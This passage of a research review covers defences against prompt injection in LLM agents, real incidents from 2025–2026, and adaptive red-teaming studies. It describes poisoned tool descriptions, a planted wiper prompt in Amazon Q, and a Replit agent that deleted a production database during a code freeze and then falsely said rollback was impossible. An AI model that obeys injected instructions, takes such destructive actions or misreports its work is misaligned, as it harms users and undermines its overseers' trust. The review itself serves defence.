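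Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the CaMeL paper reports no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop. With CaMeL, an agent using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Other researchers found that CaMeL reduced performance much more with weaker models. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on most of AgentDojo against four fixed attacks, none of which succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 58% to 38% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 37% on Llama 3.3 70B. The average time per task on Gemini rose from 11 seconds to 165. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference from earlier results,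 since CaMeL requires the model to write a whole program in advance, which is harder than choosing one step at a time. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed about 43% of tasks with or without CaMeL, because the attacks disrupted the undefended agent so often.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. FIDES controls what information reaches the model and checks the model's actions.

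Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. A summary is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to computer security work from 1976.

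FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context.
- Data may go to a recipient only if its label lists that recipient as a reader.

Suppose the malicious ticket persuaded the shop's agent to email a stranger's order history to the "audit mailbox". The second rule would still block the email, because only the stranger and the shop's staff may read that history.

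On its own, the first rule would make most agents useless, because reading a single untrusted email would make an agent's whole context untrusted and block any further consequential action. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in named variables, as Willison's controller does, and leaves trusted fields visible. When the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction. The label also records the form of the answer, so a policy can permit a refund after a yes or no but forbid one after free text.

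Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that reads three emails and creates a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner receives only a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a proposal. A second query then extracts the details, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner. Someone who sends a malicious email can therefore create a meeting with any date and guests, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

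The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of confidential data to people who shouldn't have it, but an observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls and when. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding any outwardly visible action after the agent had read something secret. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

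In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. Costa and colleagues excluded some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including Slack messages that the rules allowed, so the zero means that no attack broke the rules. The ordinary agent also had zero successful attacks once it had to follow the same rules. What FIDES adds is that the agent can do more of its work under them, as these shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

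| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four workplaces, utility is 84% without rules, 42% with them, and 50% with FIDES. The drop from 84% to 50% is still large, although a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with the variables.

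The security result also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must work out which fields a stranger could write in. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and lets it read anything, but checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For the kettle buyer's ticket, the rules might allow a refund of up to $40 on her order and an email to her address. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can carry on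 with the task.

A language model writes the rules because the right ones differ from task to task. It drafts the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, which an attacker's text may by then influence. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could cause the model to relax the rules.

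The 2026 version of Progent addresses the problem with a check that involves no language model. When the model proposes a new list of rules, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks whether the new rules would allow any tool call that the old ones wouldn't. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. Lowering the refund limit from $40 to $30 would take effect automatically, but raising it to $400 would need approval because the new rules would allow a $41 refund. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow without approval, a property that Shi, He and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

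This doesn't guarantee that the initial permissions were right, or that the person approving a change will notice a bad one. Progent also doesn't address harm that needs no extra permission. For example, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product among several valid choices, or get a false statement into the agent's answer.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Utility stayed about the same on both. The tests used a deliberately unfavourable setting in which the system approved every expansion automatically, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to these results. Most of the protection came from the first list of rules, which on its own reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, that rate fell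 to zero. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

Progent is also easier to adopt than the others. CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent, and FIDES requires a new planner, but Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers. As a proxy, it can't check tools built into the agent.

All these results come mainly from fixed attacks, but in a small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues, an attack adapted to Progent did no better than a fixed one.

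### Narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agent that accepts any task can offer reliable guarantees, at least with the current kind of language model, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle, two of which underlie Willison's proposal and CaMeL.

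| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a wrong action from the list by wording the request deceptively |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Get their own document misclassified |
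| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup that comes before the deletion |

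Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many documents. An agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department could have a separate model label each file as an invoice or not. An attacker can get a malicious file labelled as an invoice, but could achieve the same by writing a fake invoice. Context minimisation deals with direct injection. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before the model writes the answer.

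For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector. Their example bot can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the right settings page. It can't issue refunds, so nobody can trick it into giving one, but an employee would have to handle legitimate refund requests.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's lethal trifecta from data theft to other harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

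- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act autonomously, so a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The shop's agent has all three. Because C includes changing state as well as sending data, the rule covers the fraudulent refund that the trifecta missed.

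Meta's examples show that a company rarely has to remove a property. A travel assistant searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B), so Meta limits C. The assistant asks the user to confirm each booking or payment, and it visits only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant that browses freely (A and C) runs in a sandbox with no saved logins. An internal coding agent with access to production systems (B and C) reads only material from authors the company trusts.

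An agent can also switch between combinations. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The aim is to prevent any attack from completing A, B and C in sequence.

The rule is a checklist with no formal guarantee, and its value depends on how honestly a company classifies its own agent. The shop might decide that capping refunds at the price of the sender's own order is enough to remove property C. That decision is reasonable, but the rule provides no way to determine whether it's right. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action blindly, and that the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

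### When the next step depends on a stranger's text

An agent is useful partly because it can read something and then decide what to do, and these designs restrict that ability. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. Based on their percentages, this is true of about 20 of the 97 tasks. The share is 5% in Workspace, 44% in Banking and 43% in Slack. Many Banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES deliberately blocks those tasks.

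FIDES can recover some flexibility by letting the quarantined model choose from a list of approved tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. For the shop, the list might be refund, replacement or question. An attacker can choose a task from the list but can't add one. This works well for a support desk, where most tickets fall into a few types, but badly for an assistant whose owner might ask for anything. Progent instead lets the agent request new permissions as it works, but someone must be available to approve them.

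None of this helps when a user leaves the decision entirely to the agent. If someone tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will be following its user's instructions when it carries out that item. He, Zhu and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests for this reason. A limit on the action itself, such as a cap on payments, still applies.

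Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must also specify and maintain its policies, and that frequent approval requests wear people down. Willison, who had worked in application security for two decades, wrote that he had trouble thinking through such policies himself. A general-purpose agent also needs a new policy for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues note that it could clear its context and start each task with a fresh policy, but it would then lose what it had learned.

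Progent shows that a language model can do much of this work, with some loss of security. On Agent Security Bench, most of the failures occurred because the model allowed an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero. The amount of work also depends on the agent. The shop's agent has four tools and does the same job all day, so a rule that ties each refund to the sender's own order only has to be written once. A personal assistant with access to everything its owner does would need far more rules, and its owner probably couldn't write them.

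Policies are also hard to write when an agent's tools don't correspond to meaningful actions. "Refund at most $40" works as a rule for a refund tool, but an agent that operates a web browser may only have tools for clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish a payment from a cancellation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. The browser has to send a payment request to make a payment, however the agent moves the mouse. Writing rules for these messages requires help from the website's developers.

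### Poisoned tool descriptions

Separating the planner from outside data doesn't protect it from the descriptions of its own tools, which it has to read to plan. FIDES assumes the descriptions are trustworthy, but with MCP another company may have written them.

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between accounts. The agent also has access to an account backup service, which the task doesn't require. The service's description contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address for verification before any transfer. The agent follows the instruction using its ordinary email tool and never calls the backup service, so a company that monitored only the backup service would not detect the attack.

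The researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo workplace, choosing rarely used ones, and tested five existing defences. Attack success rates remained relatively high against all five, including Progent. For Progent, the attackers also wrote descriptions intended to mislead the model that drafts the rules.

Their own defence, Tool-Guard, works by keeping suspicious influences apart:

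1. The agent proposes a tool call, and a language model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. This model doesn't see the tool descriptions.
2. If the call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the tool it would have used to a separate list. In the example, that's the email tool. It may be harmless, but something seems to be steering the agent towards it.
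3. The agent then plans again twice, once with each list of tools, and Tool-Guard picks between the two proposals. The email tool remains available, but the agent no longer sees the backup service's description while deciding whether to use it.

Over repeated AgentDojo runs on three models, attacks succeeded on average between 0.4% and 1.5% of the time with Tool-Guard. Tasks used about 1.4 times as many tokens as without a defence and took 3.7 times as long. In a separate experiment, the check alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed 56% of tasks instead of 72%. Separating the tools therefore mainly helps the agent complete its tasks, while security depends on a language model's judgement, which makes Tool-Guard a weaker kind of protection than a fixed rule. An automated search for better descriptions got 2% of attacks past it.

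A company could also avoid much of the problem by reviewing a tool's description before connecting it and blocking later changes. But a description can influence an agent without mentioning another tool, and some descriptions that mention other tools are legitimate, such as an instruction to verify a user's identity before a payment.

### Tracing what caused a tool call

He, Zhu and colleagues designed AttriGuard to keep the flexibility that CaMeL gives up. It lets the agent read outside text and plan as it goes, but before each tool call it tests whether the user's request or the outside text caused the call.

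It does so by running the agent's latest step a second time with a weakened version of everything the agent has read. A language model rewrites the outside text to keep the facts but stop it from reading as an instruction. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports. For example, an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send the file. A stronger setting also removes arguments that an action is necessary. The agent's earlier actions stay the same, so any difference between the two runs should come from the rewriting.

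AttriGuard allows the original call if the agent proposes an equivalent one in the second run. If the call is missing from the second run, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to return to the user's task. If the agent calls the same tool with different arguments, another language model decides whether the original call still fits the request. With the malicious ticket, the second run would include a statement that the text asks for an order history to be sent to an "audit mailbox". An agent told by the shop to resolve a complaint about a kettle would have little reason to act on that statement, but it would still have a reason to refund the kettle.

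On AgentDojo, none of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on any of the four models. When only the code-like structures were rewritten, 12% of one type of attack succeeded in a test on GPT-4.1 mini, so turning commands into reports made a large difference. Utility without an attack fell from 60% to 54% on Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only 92 tasks, some of the difference is probably due to chance. On Gemini, AttriGuard averaged 32 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the undefended agent and 165 for CaMeL.

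AttriGuard offers no guarantee, however, because the planning agent has read the attacker's text and language models do both the rewriting and the final comparison. He, Zhu and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. It succeeded in 6.6% of the scenarios on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. Attack success rates against three other defences tested on Gemini were between 30% and 82%. A 6.6% rate might be an acceptable risk for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but a shop whose agent pays refunds would still need a limit on the refund tool, because an attacker could realistically make 200 attempts.

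## Damage in working systems, July 2025 to autumn 2026

AgentDojo's attacks take place in simulated companies, but since July 2025 real companies have lost data and money through AI agents and the products around them. In most of the well-documented cases, nobody deceived a model. Some agents deleted data or ran up bills while working on assigned tasks. In other cases, attackers stole credentials held by an AI product or planted malicious code in software that the product depended on.

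### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from written requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted his production database, the live one that an application runs on. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode. Lemkin also complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to NDTV.

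The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The lasting loss was therefore small, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated it afterwards, as it did the false statement about the rollback.

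Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". Programmers normally work on a separate copy of a database so that their mistakes don't affect customers. Lemkin's agent had access to the live database, and the freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model.

Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code (Fortune, 2025). Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Separating the databases is the most useful change because it works whatever the agent does. The agent's mistake started the incident, but it was able to delete the production database because it had excessive access.

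### A $50,000 loop

A more expensive failure also involved no attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it from press coverage of a report by Google and its security firm Mandiant. A global financial services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts and could read and write directly in its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted entry, and when the tool it called to format the entry failed, it kept trying to correct the entry. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

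The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. Churchill, whose own company runs agents unattended, argues that a billing dashboard or spending alert would have come too late. He recommends checking before every paid call whether it would exceed a spending or rate limit and, if it would, stopping the agent and notifying a person. If the agent had stopped at its 200th call, the bill would have been around $670.

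A spending limit would not have protected the transactions, though. The agent needed narrower access, such as permission to read the ledger and propose corrections for a person or a second program to apply. Churchill also writes that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. That may be true of tests that imitate attackers, but a tester could have found it by giving the agent a corrupted record. He doesn't report what the company changed.

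InfoQ (2026) traces another five-figure incident, known as DN42, to a single credential that could create any cloud resource and had no spending limit. It recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, so that the company can block the most expensive machines in that account without affecting anything else. The cloud provider would then reject any request for those machines, regardless of why the agent made it.

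### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, connects it to other systems those companies use, including Salesforce, where many keep their sales and support records. The connections rely on OAuth tokens, which let one company's software access another's without a password.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), they then got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them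 break in elsewhere. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network, published an unusually detailed account of its own losses. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. They spent hours studying how its support team worked and how many requests they could make without attracting attention. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from leftover logs. Customers sometimes paste secrets into support tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

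Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft, and notified Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare then removed Salesloft's software, disconnected all outside products from its Salesforce system, and reconnected them with new secrets, which it now changes weekly. Weekly changes might not have prevented this theft, because the attackers exported the data only five days after their first login.

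Some of Cloudflare's advice to other companies fits the attack better. Cloudflare recommends limiting each outside product to the access it needs, accepting its credentials only from expected network addresses, and watching for large exports. A chat window for website visitors probably didn't need permission to export every support case. The attackers ran the export from a server at the hosting company DigitalOcean that they hadn't used for their earlier logins, so an address restriction might have blocked it.

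The theft combined a compromised component with stolen access. The attackers did not need to trick Drift's model, and the same attack would have worked against a product without AI that held the same tokens. But agents are useful largely because they connect to many other systems, so a company that supplies agents to hundreds of customers is likely to hold many tokens. Salesloft has since announced that it will gradually retire Drift, and it presents this decision as part of a partnership with another AI vendor.

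### Malicious instructions in Amazon's coding extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the VS Code editor. In July 2025, according to Cycode, an attacker used a GitHub token with too much access to insert a malicious prompt into the extension's code, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. The prompt instructed the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" by deleting local files and cloud resources. The assistant already had the command-line tools to do this.

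A formatting mistake in the attack prevented the instructions from running, and Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0. The extension had more than 950,000 installs, but the attack may have reached only some of them. Cycode says the incident turned the assistant's tools into a "wiper", although it also reports that the attack wiped nothing.

The attack used two of the four routes to harm, because a compromised component delivered an attacker's text. This combination gets around many defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting and FIDES, for example, guard against outside text but trust the application's own instructions. An attacker who can change the extension might also be able to remove its safety checks. The most dependable safeguard would have been permissions in the user's cloud account that prevented the assistant from deleting important resources.

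### Poisoned add-ons and packages

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and extend with "skills", add-on packages that anyone can write. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found attackers distributing skills disguised as helpful automation tools. The skills contained programs that steal saved passwords, tools for controlling a computer remotely, and backdoors. Mandiant (2026) compares this to the older practice of hiding malware in software libraries.

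This was a compromised component. The attackers didn't need to deceive a model, because a malicious skill can run as a program and use any files and logins the agent's owner has left accessible. Mandiant doesn't report how many people installed the skills or what they lost. It recommends scanning skills automatically before installation. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, would limit the damage from a skill that the scanner missed.

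There is less evidence of actual losses through MCP servers. Cycode cites a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a connector downloaded more than 437,000 times, that could let an attacker run commands on a user's machine, but it reports no attack that used the flaw. It also cites a security analysis in which researchers connected five MCP servers to one agent and compromised one of them. Their attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time and affected the other servers' operations 72.4% of the time. These findings justify vetting a server before connecting it, but they don't measure how often attackers have compromised one in practice.

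Mandiant investigated a more damaging case at a company that provides software online. An attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker used that package to steal the developer's GitHub tokens and release Shai-Hulud, a self-copying worm, into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The worm stole source code and any secrets it found. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected another employee who downloaded it.

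It's unclear how the attacker got the assistant to recommend the package. They might have planted text for it to read or controlled the session directly. In either case, the company needed a check on what the assistant could install. Mandiant recommends comparing every package an assistant suggests with an approved list and verifying its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also recommends keeping tokens where editor extensions can't read them.

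Attackers have also used prompt injection. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to many incidents linked to a group called TeamPCP, which stole credentials for AI services and companies' private AI data. Prompt injection was one of more than half a dozen methods the group used, and it served to manipulate coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. This confirms Willison's early objection that attackers can inject instructions into the filter too. Mandiant doesn't say how much of the theft depended on prompt injection.

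### How Google and Mandiant gathered their cases

Companies hire Mandiant to investigate break-ins and test their defences. Its September 2026 report draws on "frontline field observations" by Mandiant and Google's threat researchers. Mandiant selected the report's case studies of attacks to illustrate new ways of using AI, so they show what attackers can do but not how often each kind of attack happens.

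The report also includes both real attacks and Mandiant's own tests, which are easy to confuse in a summary. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of the tests. Mandiant's testers told an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it a token for an outside GitHub repository that they controlled. The company had approved connections to all of GitHub, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive code into the testers' repository. Approving only the company's own GitHub accounts would have prevented this.

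Mandiant's tests often combined prompt injection with an ordinary security flaw. An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience*, published in March 2026, describes a test in which testers found they could write to someone else's profile by changing a user ID. They left a malicious prompt there, which made the agent email them the victim's private data at every login. In several other tests, a chatbot's order lookup was vulnerable to SQL injection, and the testers retrieved records from the order system without having to deceive the model.

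For the March edition, Mandiant also drew on security assessments and threat-modelling exercises with its clients. It concluded that new attacks specific to AI were rarely the most pressing problem. More often, companies had no inventory of their AI systems, didn't track the components they used, or had given people access to files they shouldn't see. Excessive permissions can go unnoticed for years when nobody knows where to look, but an AI assistant that searches everything makes the exposed files easy to find. At one company, executives had asked for protection against model theft even though the company had no model of its own and its application used another firm's over the internet.

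Google's later investigations found larger bills than the accounting agent's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' access to language models and either use it at the companies' expense or sell it. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The findings come from incident investigations at several cloud and model providers, with victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. The thieves use the models rather than the victims' agents, but companies keep similar credentials in their agents.

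### Injection or ordinary failures of access?

Several of these losses had more than one cause. In the table, "loose access" means that a credential or agent could do more than its job required, or that attackers used stolen credentials.

| Case | Prompt injection | Loose access | Compromised component | Agent's mistake | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Yes | No | Yes | A production database, later recovered |
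| Accounting agent | No | Yes | No | Yes | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No | Customer records and credentials from many companies |
| Amazon Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| OpenClaw skills | Not needed | Unclear | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Hijacked coding assistant | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Source code and secrets |
| TeamPCP | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | AI credentials and private data |
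| Stolen model access | None reported | Yes | No | No | Over $100,000 a day in some cases |

Loose access contributed to at least six of the eight cases, and prompt injection definitely played a part in two. The Amazon attack failed, and nobody has published a figure for the losses that injection caused in the TeamPCP case. Both cases with a reported dollar figure involved loose access and no reported injection. Eight publicised cases are too few to calculate shares from, but they show that a company can suffer serious losses even if its model resists every injected instruction.

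Evidence on break-ins in general is consistent with this. Introducing Mandiant's annual study of the break-ins it investigates, Google Cloud attributes the vast majority of successful ones to "fundamental human and systemic failures" and says it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But most of these break-ins didn't involve agents, so the study can't show which causes are most common in incidents that do.

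The two explanations also overlap. If the Amazon prompt had run, its victims would have lost data both because of the attacker's text and because the assistant could delete so much. Asking which control would have reduced the loss is more useful to a company choosing what to fix first. Tighter permissions or spending limits would have helped in most of these cases. Training a model to resist injection would have helped in two or three at most, and possibly not against the Amazon prompt, which arrived as part of the application.

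### What companies don't report

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift thefts might have affected, but by early September 2025 only 22 companies had confirmed publicly that they were among them. Some of the others may have lost nothing, and some may have informed their customers privately. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated because it used Drift and found that the attackers might have had access to one email account.

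Public accounts also leave out causes. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why it had stored customers' tokens in the cloud environment they reached. Sometimes the victim can't find the cause either. Google Cloud warns that some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90, so the record of how the intruder got in may be gone.

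Prompt injection is probably harder to detect than a stolen token. Cloudflare could trace the Drift attackers to the second because they logged in from unfamiliar addresses and ran unusual queries. A hijacked agent uses its normal identity and often its normal tools. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the agent read before it acted, and a company that logs only tool calls won't have it. Mandiant advises monitoring for suspicious sequences, such as an agent that reads a database and immediately contacts an outside service, but legitimate agents do that too.

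The agents' own mistakes may be even less visible. The Replit case became public because Lemkin posted about it as it happened. A shop whose agent refunds $400 instead of $40 may never notice, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Researchers, by contrast, routinely publish successful injections. EchoLeak became one of the best-known agent attacks although nobody has confirmed that criminals used it. Mandiant, like other security vendors, has commercial reasons to emphasise new threats, which makes its conclusion about basic security failures more credible.

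The losses so far also reflect how companies have used AI. In March 2026 Mandiant reported that most organisations it saw either used another firm's model unmodified or connected one to their own data and tools. Fewer were training models or developing autonomous agents. Attackers could therefore make more money from stolen credentials than from injected instructions, but that may change as companies give agents more authority to make payments, delete data and send messages.

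## Testing defences against attackers who adapt, October 2025 to November 2026

Most attack success rates reported for defences up to 2025 came from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote in advance. A real attacker whose first message fails can write another, and an adaptive attack imitates this by revising the message based on how the defended system responds. CAISI had already raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for it. From October 2025, other researchers used this approach against the defences.

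### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the team got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
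|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (for jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
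| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) had allowed as few as 1% of attacks to succeed. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had allowed 2%. The attacks that beat the prompt-based defences were the same kind as those that beat an undefended model, so the extra wording had done little beyond blocking already known attacks.

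MELON, a more elaborate defence related to AttriGuard, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the outside text. This relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the dummy task, which is an unreliable assumption once the design has been published.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They gave their automated attackers plenty of computing time and, for the filters, the confidence score assigned to each message, which few real attackers would see. They also tested different defences on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

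The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. In a subset of scenarios attempted by both the participants and an automated attacker, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A company that tested its agent only with this automated attacker would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of those scenarios.

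The results overturned the evidence for defences based on prompts, filters and training on known attacks. The twelve defences tested didn't include system-level ones such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, which restrict an agent's actions from outside the model.

### A public contest against 13 models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested the models themselves through a three-week red-teaming contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of their 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

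The agents used business tools, edited software projects or operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard. In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent mail mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

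Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. However, attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

More capable models were slightly harder to hijack on average, but with so few models the relationship could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

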